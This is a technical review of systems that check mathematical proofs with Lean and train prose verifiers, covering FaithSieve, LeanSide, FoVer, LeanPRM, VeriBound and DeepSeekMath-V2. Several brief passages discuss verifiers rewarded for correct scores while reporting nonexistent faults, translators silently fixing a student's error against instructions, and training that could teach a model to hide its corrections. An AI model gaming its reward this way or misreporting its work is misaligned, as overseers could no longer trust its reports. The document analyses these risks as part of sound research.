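Experts also checked individual parts of the system. Breaking up the steps preserved the original first error in 43 of 50 sampled proofs. In the other seven, later stages had little chance of finding the right step for the right reason. The suspicion search did better, covering the first error in 23 of 25 wrong proofs.

The audit of the faithfulness test is less reassuring. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements.

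| Experts' judgement | Test accepted | Test rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

The test accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 89%, meaning that 89% of the accepted statements were faithful. But 85% of all the statements were faithful, so accepting every statement would have given a precision only four percentage points lower. Of the 13 wrongly accepted statements, six were empty or trivial, five had added or strengthened assumptions and five had weaker conclusions, with some overlap.

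This is hard to reconcile with the 10.6 points that GPT-5.4 lost when the team relaxed the test. One possible explanation is that the test also triggers revisions, so many statements in the sample may already have been repaired. The audit would then measure only the test's final decision, not the benefit of its reports.

FaithSieve also takes a lot of compute. With GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as direct judging. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether using the same number of tokens would help without Lean. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking mode off, on 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of reasoning chains about tasks such as arithmetic and matching brackets.

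| Method | Exactly right | Tokens relative to FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Average single judgement | 51.6% | 0.4% |
| Vote among 241 judgements | 51.0% | 100% |
| Panel of isolated reviewers | 52.0% | 124% |
| Splitting the proof, then challenging and defending each suspected error | 55.5% | 83% |
| FaithSieve | 61.0% | 100% |

Voting didn't help because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes. On 90 of the 200 problems, all 241 judgements were identical. Extra tokens alone therefore probably don't explain FaithSieve's gain with this model. The team didn't run these controls with GPT-5.4 or on the olympiad proofs, and a stronger model might make better use of the tokens.

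### LeanSide: checking people's own proofs

The systems so far work mostly on text from models or textbooks. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) is a checker for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course, who can type a proof or upload a photo of a handwritten one. It splits the text into minimal inferences and turns each into a Lean lemma, whose assumptions come from the problem and from what the student has already introduced. A prover tries to prove each lemma separately, and if it proves them all, another component checks whether the lemmas together prove the theorem.

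LeanSide also translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and shows it beside the student's sentence, so the student can judge whether the step was formalized correctly. The component that writes this text receives only the Lean code and its error messages, so it can't copy what the student wrote.

The system's library marks the lemmas that the course's grading scheme expects students to state. If the prover needs more than one of these to verify a step, the system warns the student that the step is too large. This sets a practical limit on what counts as one step, but the researchers had to prepare the library for each question.

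The study covered 137 proofs from 23 sessions. Experts judged 56 to be fully correct, 57 to contain an error, and 24 to be correct but incomplete. LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs and called another four incomplete. The experts then judged single inferences.

| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Unfaithful translation | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
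| Faithful translation, wrong verdict | 40 of 1,020 (4%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |

Few individual steps raised false alarms, but the proofs averaged more than eight steps, so false alarms still affected a fifth of the correct proofs. Many arose because the library lacked a lemma for an unusual approach. Others came from unstated conventions. For example, a student who writes P = UΣV may expect the reader to know that these are matrices, but the translator may treat them as real numbers. LeanSide passed only one incorrect step, which it had classified as a restatement of a known fact and therefore didn't verify.

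Incorrect steps were about eleven times as likely as correct ones to be translated unfaithfully, mainly because of automatic repair. If a student leaves out a transpose, for example, the matrices may have incompatible dimensions, and Lean will reject the statement. The translator retries until Lean accepts it, and may fix the student's mistake in the process, despite instructions to preserve the original meaning. This happened in 12 cases. Safe, HERMES and FaithSieve also retry until Lean accepts the statement, so they may have the same bias. An average faithfulness rate can hide this bias because most steps in a typical sample are correct.

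Students often recognized unfaithful translations, agreeing with the experts on 83% of them. Some found their own mistake by noticing that the verified statement differed from what they had written. But students paid more attention to error messages than to green marks. In three cases they overlooked an unfaithful translation and then spent time on unproductive changes.

Even when a formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the original reasoning can still have a gap. One student learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, which wasn't the student's reason. Another found that the prover had used the theorem's final conclusion to justify an earlier step, which made the argument circular. In both cases the prover bypassed the student's reasoning within a single step, so splitting a proof into small units reduces the locality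 problem but doesn't remove it.

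## Training a prose verifier on labels from a formal checker

Safe, HERMES and FaithSieve run a formal checker on every new piece of reasoning they judge, which takes many model calls each time. A developer can instead run the checker once, on a set of training examples, and use its verdicts as step labels. A model trained on those labels then judges ordinary prose without the checker. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the labels and on whether the model's training carries over to the prose it will judge.

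*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. It had a model translate theorems and proofs into Lean, used Lean's error reports to label the steps by the first-error rule, and trained a verifier on these labels. It trained a second verifier only on whether each whole translation compiled. When picking a translation that compiles from several candidates, the verifier trained on step labels succeeded 33% to 41% of the time on three test sets, about two points more than the other. But this verifier judged Lean code, so the result doesn't show that the labels help with prose.

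### FoVer: formulas in training, prose in testing

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that transfer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. Their method, FoVer, labels steps that are already in a formal language, so nothing needs translating. Two small models wrote the dataset's 40,000 steps, half of which are wrong. Z3 labelled the 20,000 steps from FLD×2 logic problems, and Isabelle labelled the 20,000 from formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

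A small example shows how the labelling works. The premises are A, A → B and B → C, and the goal is C. A model writes two steps:

1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

Z3 tests each step by negating its conclusion and checking whether the negation and the premises can all be true. A, A → B and "not B" can't all be true, so the first step is valid. B, A → B and "not C" are all true when A and B are true and C is false, so the second step is invalid. The model cited A → B where it needed B → C.

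Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To check every step, Kamoi and colleagues ran Isabelle once per step, replacing the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`. Each label therefore shows whether a step is valid if the earlier claims are true, and the first-error rule does not apply. But checking steps separately can miss a circular argument. A proof of A that consists of "assume A; therefore A" contains no invalid step, but it never justifies the assumption. To avoid this problem, they left out logic problems whose solutions introduce assumptions, so the logic half of the data has no proofs by contradiction.

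They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and used the probability of "correct" as the step's score. The tests were all in prose. The first row of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50. The other rows give the share of correct answers when the model chose among seven solutions.

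| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in *ProcessBench* (AUROC) | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics, best of seven | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Logic, best of seven | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Three BIG-Bench Hard tasks, best of seven | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Both models became much better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, but this barely improved their choice of answers. Qwen's gain in mathematics was about 14 problems out of roughly 1,000. One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team point out, is that best-of-N selection rewards a correct answer even if the solution contains a flawed step. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution may therefore get a lower best-of-N score.

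Part of the AUROC gains may come from learning how to use the two labels, since the untrained models had only written instructions for an unfamiliar task. Kamoi and colleagues compared FoVer with PRMs trained on human and sampled labels, but only on tasks outside mathematics, and those PRMs were trained mainly on mathematics. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, FoVer training raised average best-of-seven accuracy on five benchmarks by only 0.7 points.

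FoVer's training may also make a model too strict. One problem was to find the integer x for which x/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. The solution correctly narrowed x to between 4.2 and 245/45, then rounded 245/45 to 5.44. The rounding is harmless because x still has to be 5, but training lowered Llama's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### LeanPRM: one sentence for each tactic

*LeanPRM* (October 2026) describes a way to get formal labels for prose itself. The researchers started with about 17,800 theorem statements already in Lean, most from collections of competition-style problems, and processed each one in four stages.

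1. **Writing.** A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, tries to prove the theorem in one attempt. Every step pairs a sentence of prose with the Lean line that carries it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it might then repair its mistakes or give up, and the researchers wanted to keep its natural mistakes.
2. **Compiling.** Lean checks the formal proof. An error in a Lean line points to the sentence paired with it.
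3. **Sorting.** A second model call reads the steps and Lean's report. If the proof compiled, the model checks that the prose matches it. If not, the model decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. It may repair the syntax once, and it discards a proof if the prose and the Lean code disagree.
4. **Labelling.** If the proof compiles, every step counts as correct. Otherwise the first-error rule applies.

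Lean tactics therefore set the size of the prose steps. The prompt instructs the model to use one tactic per step and no more than 40 steps, and not to prove the main argument with a single call to `linarith`, `nlinarith` or `omega`, which would leave one sentence to cover many inferences.

The sorting stage is needed because a sound sentence can have a faulty Lean line. In the running example, suppose the model writes the correct sentence "so (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0" but pairs it with the tactic `ring` instead of `linarith`. Lean reports an error, since `ring` proves identities and doesn't use the assumption that x² − 5x + 6 = 0. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutoring system that treats most such errors as the student's mistakes, though the paper acknowledges that the translation into Lean may be the cause.

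The model assigns each failure to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case. The other four concern the formalization, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or a tactic that can't prove its goal. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in a formalization class. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and 6,370 of the proofs were correct throughout.

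### The verifier's reward

The verifier, based on Qwen3-4B, sees only the theorem and the numbered sentences. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The researchers train it with GRPO, using this reward:

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · V

V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a proof with an error, R_step = R_c · R_i, where R_c is the fraction of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and R_i is the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

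Suppose a six-step proof goes wrong at step 5, so steps 5 and 6 are labelled incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, for a reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. A verifier that flags steps 4 to 6 has R_c = 3/4 and R_i = 1, for a reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. Flagging one step too early therefore lowers the reward less than flagging one step too late whenever the error comes in the second half of a proof.

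The product is meant to stop the verifier from giving every step the same label. If the verifier accepts all six steps, its reward is 0. Rejecting all six also makes R_step 0, but the verifier still gets 0.3 for the correct overall verdict. It would get nothing for rejecting every step of a correct proof.

### Comparison with human labels

The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K's human labels, using the same method and number of updates. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones.

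| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | Accuracy in locating the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The 14.4-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because its 200 proofs come from the same procedure and the same models as the training data. The leads of more than nine points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are stronger evidence. A third copy of the model, trained to solve problems instead of checking proofs, did no better than the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and worse on the other benchmarks, so mathematical training alone doesn't explain the gains.

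The LeanPRM verifier again improved less at choosing among proofs than at judging them. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad problems. With 16 proofs to choose from, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice. The gain over chance is about one problem in 30. The verifier only accepts or rejects a proof, so the selection method chooses at random among the accepted proofs.

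Four large commercial models did better on the same task without special training, reaching balanced accuracies of 81% to 85% on IMO-GradingBench. A small verifier may still be useful where computation is limited, as in reinforcement learning, which requires very many judgements.

### Why the order reversed on *ProcessBench*

A model's F1 score on the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything. LeanPRM training left this score almost unchanged, while PRM800K training raised it by nearly nine points.

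The researchers attribute most of the gap to different standards of justification. Their labels mark the first step that the proof doesn't justify, even if the claim is true. Zheng and colleagues told the *ProcessBench* annotators to count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A verifier trained on Lean's stricter standard would flag some steps too early, as FoVer's model did with the rounded number.

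Some indirect evidence supports this. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the first error the annotators marked rose from 158 to 236 and then 379, about 17% of the benchmark's flawed solutions. But the training data changed during that run, and nobody has checked whether the early flags fall on true but unjustified steps. PRM800K also has the advantage of resembling *ProcessBench*, since both use problems from the MATH dataset. Hard2Verify's standard is closer to Lean's, since its instructions, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces, count a step as incorrect if it contains an error or depends on an earlier error.

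The human labels aren't neutral either. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts on each solution and kept it only if three agreed on where the first error was. They discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. The first three experts had agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many borderline steps, including some on which a strict and a lenient reader would differ.

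### What the label audit found

No human checked the LeanPRM labels. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check samples without seeing the labels. It first read 99 whole proofs from a version of the collection that still included the formalization failures. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit covered the first failing step itself, in 30 examples from each of six classes. "Sound" means the judge considered the step true and adequately justified.

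| Class of failure | Judged sound | Kept in the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | No |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | No |
| Other formalization failure | 26 of 30 | No |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | No |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | Yes |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | Yes |

The judge found 77% to 93% of the steps in the formalization classes sound, so the researchers were right to remove them. But it also found 43% of the steps sound in the two largest mathematical classes, which the researchers kept. With 60 steps checked, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 32% to 56%. *LeanPRM* attributes most of these cases to the sorting model misclassifying steps whose mathematics was correct but whose Lean line was faulty.

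The two classes account for about half of the incorrect proofs in the final dataset. If the judge was right, at least about a fifth of all the incorrect proofs have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step, even if there are no such mistakes in the four smaller mathematical classes, which the audit didn't cover. The first-error rule can turn one mistaken failure at step 3 of a ten-step proof into as many as eight bad labels.

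The judge may have been wrong too. For the second audit, it was told that a proof checker had flagged the step, which could have made it too ready to find fault. But it may also have missed real gaps. Claude Opus 5 was one of four commercial models that all mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. One of these proofs ends with the step "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". The definition is harmless, but the step is labelled "incorrect" because the proof stops there without reaching its conclusion. All four models accepted the step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) argues that human labels are hard to replace in this area because judging a prose proof is often subjective.

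The two kinds of label therefore deserve different levels of trust. A "correct" label means that Lean accepted a proof and a model judged that the prose matches it. An "incorrect" label means that a model judged that a failure in Lean came from an error in the mathematics. Lean's verdict on the formal line is exact in both cases, but the label on the sentence can be wrong if the model misjudges.

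### The missing comparisons

The results don't show that the verifier improved because of Lean's labels. Besides their labels, LeanPRM and PRM800K differ in the kind of problem, the style of writing and the models that wrote the solutions. A verifier trained on long proofs by a recent Claude model might do better on olympiad proofs however the training proofs were labelled. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

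Zhang and colleagues had such a control when they compared sampled labels with a judge's labels, since both sets covered the same solutions. The equivalent for LeanPRM would be to have a model such as Claude Opus 5 label the 10,264 training proofs, then train a new verifier on those labels. If the new verifier did as well as the original, Lean would have added little beyond a reason to write the proofs in small steps. Labels from models are a realistic alternative, since *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a prose verifier trained on a large set of them, with human audits.

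Zhang and colleagues also combined their two sources of labels by keeping only the solutions for which both methods placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also reports that such filtering can make automatic labels more reliable. Applying it to LeanPRM would remove many of the incorrect proofs that the audit disputed, but also some of the subtle errors that only Lean caught.

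The researchers could also have tested whether the verifier needs step labels at all by training another copy on Lean's verdict for the whole proof, as Lu and colleagues did for translations. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), prompting a model to judge a proof one step at a time did no better than prompting it to judge the whole. That experiment involved no training on step labels, so it doesn't settle the question for LeanPRM.

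### Do VeriBound's guarantees apply?

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's transfer with a mathematical bound on a verifier's error. Leaving out the details of the last term, their main result is:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D · (1 + 2L) + sampling error

Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong. D is the total variation distance between the training steps and the test steps, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of steps in training and its probability at test time. L measures how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar steps. The sampling error shrinks with more training examples.

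The bound isn't useful for FoVer because D is close to 1. The set of all steps written in the training data's notation contains nearly every training step and almost no prose step, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by nearly 1. The right side of the inequality is then at least about 1, which the error can't exceed anyway. Rahman and Alsharari report bounds for values of D from 0.05 to 0.30, which are far too low for a move from formulas to prose.

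LeanPRM's training steps are in prose, so D may be smaller, but other assumptions fail. The bound treats the training steps as independent draws, but steps from one proof share a theorem and an argument, and under the first-error rule, labelling one step incorrect determines the labels of all later steps. Counting each proof as a single example would be safer. LeanPRM has about 14 steps per proof, so this alone would make the part of the sampling error that depends on the square root of the sample size nearly four times as large.

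The bound also assumes that a step has the same true label in training and testing. Suppose the training and test steps come from the same distribution, but 10% are true claims without enough justification, which Lean's standard rejects and *ProcessBench* accepts. A verifier that had learned Lean's standard perfectly would be wrong on 10% of the test steps, although D and the training error would both be zero. The inequality could still hold if Δ counted these as labelling errors. But Δ would then measure the disagreement between the two standards, so a reliable checker would not guarantee that it is small.

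Some of the published details are also inconsistent. *VeriBound* defines a verifier's score as the probability that a step is wrong, but its rule for best-of-N selection picks the solution with the highest total score, which favours solutions with more errors. One row of its results gives an error bound of 16.8% and an accuracy of 78.6%. If both figures describe the same test, the error would be 21.4%, which is above the bound.

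## Finding which reasoning the units leave out

LeanPRM's prose fits Lean because a model wrote each sentence to match one tactic. Developers who want to label existing solutions can't control how the text was written, so they need to know how much of it a unit can cover before they choose that unit. They can find this out with a small audit.

### Auditing a corpus

1. Draw whole solutions at random, with separate samples for each source, each level of difficulty, and right and wrong answers. Wrong solutions need their own sample because translators handle flawed steps differently, as the LeanSide study found.
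2. Split each solution into items. Every separate claim is an item, and so is every remark that makes no claim.
3. Have two people sort the items by kind independently, and record where they disagree.
4. For each candidate unit, mark whether it can hold the item as written, could hold it after a rewrite, or can't hold it at all.
5. Mark the items that the final answer depends on.
6. Count the items each unit can hold, then count the solutions in which it can hold every necessary item.

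The two counts can differ widely. If a unit holds 95% of the necessary items and the misses are independent, it holds every necessary item in only about 36% of solutions that have 20. Items from the same solution tend to resemble each other, so the audit's precision depends mainly on the number of solutions. With 100 solutions, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

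### A worked example

The invented solution below uses many kinds of reasoning in ten lines. The problem is to find the largest possible value of xy when x and y are positive real numbers that add up to 10.

1. The plan is to find an upper bound for xy and then a pair that reaches it.
2. Since 4 · 6 = 24 and 5 · 5 = 25, the answer is probably 25.
3. Squaring x + y = 10 gives x² + 2xy + y² = 100, but that doesn't seem to help, so try something else.
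4. Without loss of generality, x ≥ y.
5. Substituting y = 10 − x gives xy = x(10 − x).
6. Completing the square gives x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)².
7. A square is never negative, so xy ≤ 25.
8. A sketch shows the same bound: the part of an x-by-y rectangle that sticks out of a 5-by-5 square fits into the gap above the rectangle.
9. By line 2, x = y = 5 reaches the bound, so the maximum is 25.
10. This agrees with the trial products, so it is almost certainly right.

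These lines contain 13 items. The last three columns give the number each unit can hold as written.

| Kind | Lines | Items | Tactic | Deduction | Equation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inference from earlier results | 7, 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Symmetry | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagram | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan, guess or abandoned attempt | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
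| Appeal to evidence | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Only five items are necessary for the answer: the product 5 · 5 = 25 and lines 5, 6, 7 and 9. Tactics and deductions can represent all five, while equation steps can represent three. So a deduction checker would leave out nearly half of the text but still cover the whole proof. The product is in line 2, which is otherwise a guess, so an auditor who classified whole lines and discarded the guesses would have lost it.

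### Plans, guesses and abandoned attempts

The plan in line 1 contains no claim about x or y. Line 2 is harder to classify because a translator could turn "the answer is probably 25" into the theorem that the maximum is 25. Lean would then prove the theorem, but line 2 contains no claim that the theorem follows from two products.

The equation in line 3 is correct, but dropping it is a mistake. Since x² + y² is at least 2xy, the equation gives 100 ≥ 4xy, which is the bound the solution needed. A validity checker would accept the equation but would not assess the decision to drop it, because that decision concerns progress rather than validity.

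Reasoning of this kind is easy to find. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces parts of their reasoning. In one passage, an agent accepts another's correction, drops its planned route, and notes that the statement may still be true. In another, an agent misremembers a quantity as 1, finds that a known formula doesn't fit, and corrects the value to 2. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they don't show how common such passages are.

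A trainer could leave these items unlabelled or grade them separately for progress. Counting them as failed steps would teach a model to stop planning and to hide its corrections.

### Symmetry

Line 4 is a sound step, but an entailment test would reject it because the premise x + y = 10 doesn't entail x ≥ y. For example, x could be 4 and y could be 6. "Without loss of generality" is a claim about the whole problem. It means that a proof for pairs with x ≥ y would be enough, because swapping the two numbers changes neither their sum nor their product.

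Lean can express this because a tactic may change the goal. Mathlib has a tactic for it, `wlog`:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 10) : x * y ≤ 25 := by
  wlog hxy : y ≤ x
  · have h1 := this y x (by linarith) (by linarith)
    linarith
  · have hy : y = 10 - x := by linarith
    subst hy
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 5)]
```

The first bullet justifies the symmetry by applying the result for the other order, which Lean names `this`, to the case x < y with x and y swapped. The second bullet is the main proof. A deduction format could express the same argument as two cases, but someone would have to write the case that the prose leaves out. More complex symmetries take more work to justify. If a geometry proof places a triangle with one corner at the origin, the formal version needs a proof that moving and turning the triangle doesn't affect the result.

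### Diagrams

*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (Litterick, Vernitski and Woods, 2026) formalizes a property that mathematicians often explain with a drawing. For a function on the numbers 0 to 3, they write the numbers clockwise around a circle and again around a larger one, then draw a line from each number on one circle to its value on the other. The function preserves orientation if the lines can be drawn without crossing. A function with the values 1, 2, 3, 0 preserves orientation, but one with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 does not, although it does on any three of the four numbers. Published papers have overlooked this exception, and two of them needed corrections.

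The researchers replaced the drawing with a count of how many times a function's values drop. The values of an orientation-preserving function drop at most once in a full trip around the circle. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 drops twice, once in the middle and once from the last 1 back to the first 0. Even this count took several definitions, one of which has to establish that a list isn't empty before taking an element from it. Lean then computed the right answer for 0, 1, 0, 1. The researchers didn't prove the general theorem about when triples are enough, because they judged it would take an inordinate amount of work.

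Lean's result concerns lists of numbers, and its connection to lines on a page remains informal. A translation of line 8 of the invented solution would probably leave its connection to the picture informal too. The part that sticks out measures x − 5 by y, and the gap measures 5 by x − 5, so moving the part into the gap leaves a square with sides of x − 5 uncovered. A translator would likely write this as xy = 25 − (x − 5)², which repeats line 6 and leaves the picture unchecked. Litterick and colleagues hold that arguments resting on intuition, including many geometric ones, cannot be encoded in Lean. But intuition had misled experts in their own example, which shows why a check on such arguments would be useful.

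### Missing concepts and appeals to evidence

Some steps look like ordinary deductions but use a concept that the formal library lacks. An auditor can't tell that the concept is missing from the sentence alone and has to search the library. Whoever adds the concept has to choose a definition, and Lean can't check that it is the intended one.

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) gives an example from number theory. It relies on the "quality" of a list of whole numbers, which is a ratio of two logarithms. The ratio is normally undefined when its denominator is zero, but Lean defines division by zero as zero, so Tan's definition gives a value where the original has none. This does no harm in the proofs, because the denominator is never zero for the lists they use, but a reader has to check that.

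Coverage can vary widely between fields for this and other reasons, so an audit of one field is a poor guide to another. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that translates theorems and their proofs into Lean, using 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Working with the coding agent Claude Code, the system succeeded on 95.0% of the theorems in algebra and 92.0% of those in number theory, but on only 70.7% of those in logic and related fields.

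Line 10 fits no unit for a different reason. Its two trial products make the answer more plausible without entailing it, so a strict checker has to reject the line or skip it. Predictions have the same problem. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents' shared plan estimated that one major theorem would take another one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. No proof could have tested that estimate. In law and medicine, much of the argument may rest on evidence and judgement, which could be one reason VeriCoT passed so few chains in those fields.

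### What formalization costs

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. In the running example, the Lean proof of x = 2 or x = 3 has about 150 characters, not counting the theorem statement and indentation, and the prose proof has about 210, so the factor is about 0.7. The Lean proof is shorter because `linarith` does the algebra and Mathlib already contains the zero-product rule.

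Without such help, the factor rises quickly. Litterick and colleagues estimated that, with their own definition of "increasing", it would take dozens of lines to prove that an increasing sequence stays increasing when terms are removed. With the library's definition, they proved it in two lines.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, it has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, while Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. That is about 100,000 lines of Lean per page, but the ratio isn't a de Bruijn factor because much of the Lean code proves background results that Wiles could cite.

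The Fermat run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of its 29,511 theorems. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize, in three days, a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus, on October 18, 2026, and that the Lean version was ready the next day.

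*Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) compares the 17 hours OpenAI needed for the Lean version of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page. Thakker estimates that the cost has fallen by about four orders of magnitude. The comparison is very rough, because the first figure is the elapsed time for computers to produce a whole proof and the second is human labour per page.

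AIPROVER's prices are more useful for planning a dataset. Jana and colleagues report $0.32 per attempt for the system alone and $1.55 with Claude Code, and they allow four attempts per theorem. At the higher price, 10,000 theorems would cost up to $62,000. If the success rate stayed the same, about 2,000 theorems would still have no acceptable translation.

### The case for judging prose directly

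A verifier that reads ordinary prose doesn't need the proof translated into a formal language, and it can judge arguments that rely on symmetry or on concepts Mathlib lacks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this approach on hard proofs. Its verifier reads a whole proof and lists the faults it finds. It scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

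Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and made its judgement part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the meta-verifier itself rated that quality.

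The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of own score) · (quality of own report)

The model gets a higher reward for correctly reporting that its proof failed than for giving the failed proof full marks. When a proof deserves 0, the reward is 0.24 if the model scores it 0 in a sound report, and 0 if the model gives it full marks.

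For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, ran the verifier on each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

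The evidence comes from competition problems, which have short proofs that experts can check. A model may repeat the same mistake, as Qwen3.5-9B did in the FaithSieve experiments, so 64 readings by one model are not 64 independent checks. The verifier scores whole proofs. Its reports may point to a particular sentence, but its training never tested whether it found the first error.

Shao and colleagues accept that formal proof in Lean offers a guarantee their verifier can't, and they expect better informal reasoning to make formal proofs easier to find.

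### The case for formalizing everything

Others think translation is now easy enough to use routinely. Lance Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that people no longer need to write Lean code, because AI can generate it. Anthropic expects that write-ups meant for human readers will commonly come with a formal proof.

Recent releases support this view, at least for major results. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people and a model prepared manuscripts for ten results, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. For the larger release of October 6, 2026, however, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces Lean versions of "many of the proofs" rather than all of them, with more to follow.

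AIPROVER aims to make this affordable for researchers with less money. It combines an open model of 119 billion parameters with a program that controls how the model uses Lean and other tools, and the developers improve the two in turn. During training, an automatic test tries to prove that the model's theorem and a reference version imply each other. A complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, while an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50. The rewards therefore favour stating the right theorem over finishing a proof, whereas a reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof would do the opposite.

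Claude Code produced a complete proof of the right theorem for 41.9% of the test set on its own and for 79.8% with AIPROVER's help. With AIPROVER, every theorem had at least one attempt that compiled, so the remaining fifth failed because the Lean code did not match the intended theorem's meaning. Two language models judged whether the meanings matched, because the test theorems have no reference version in Lean.

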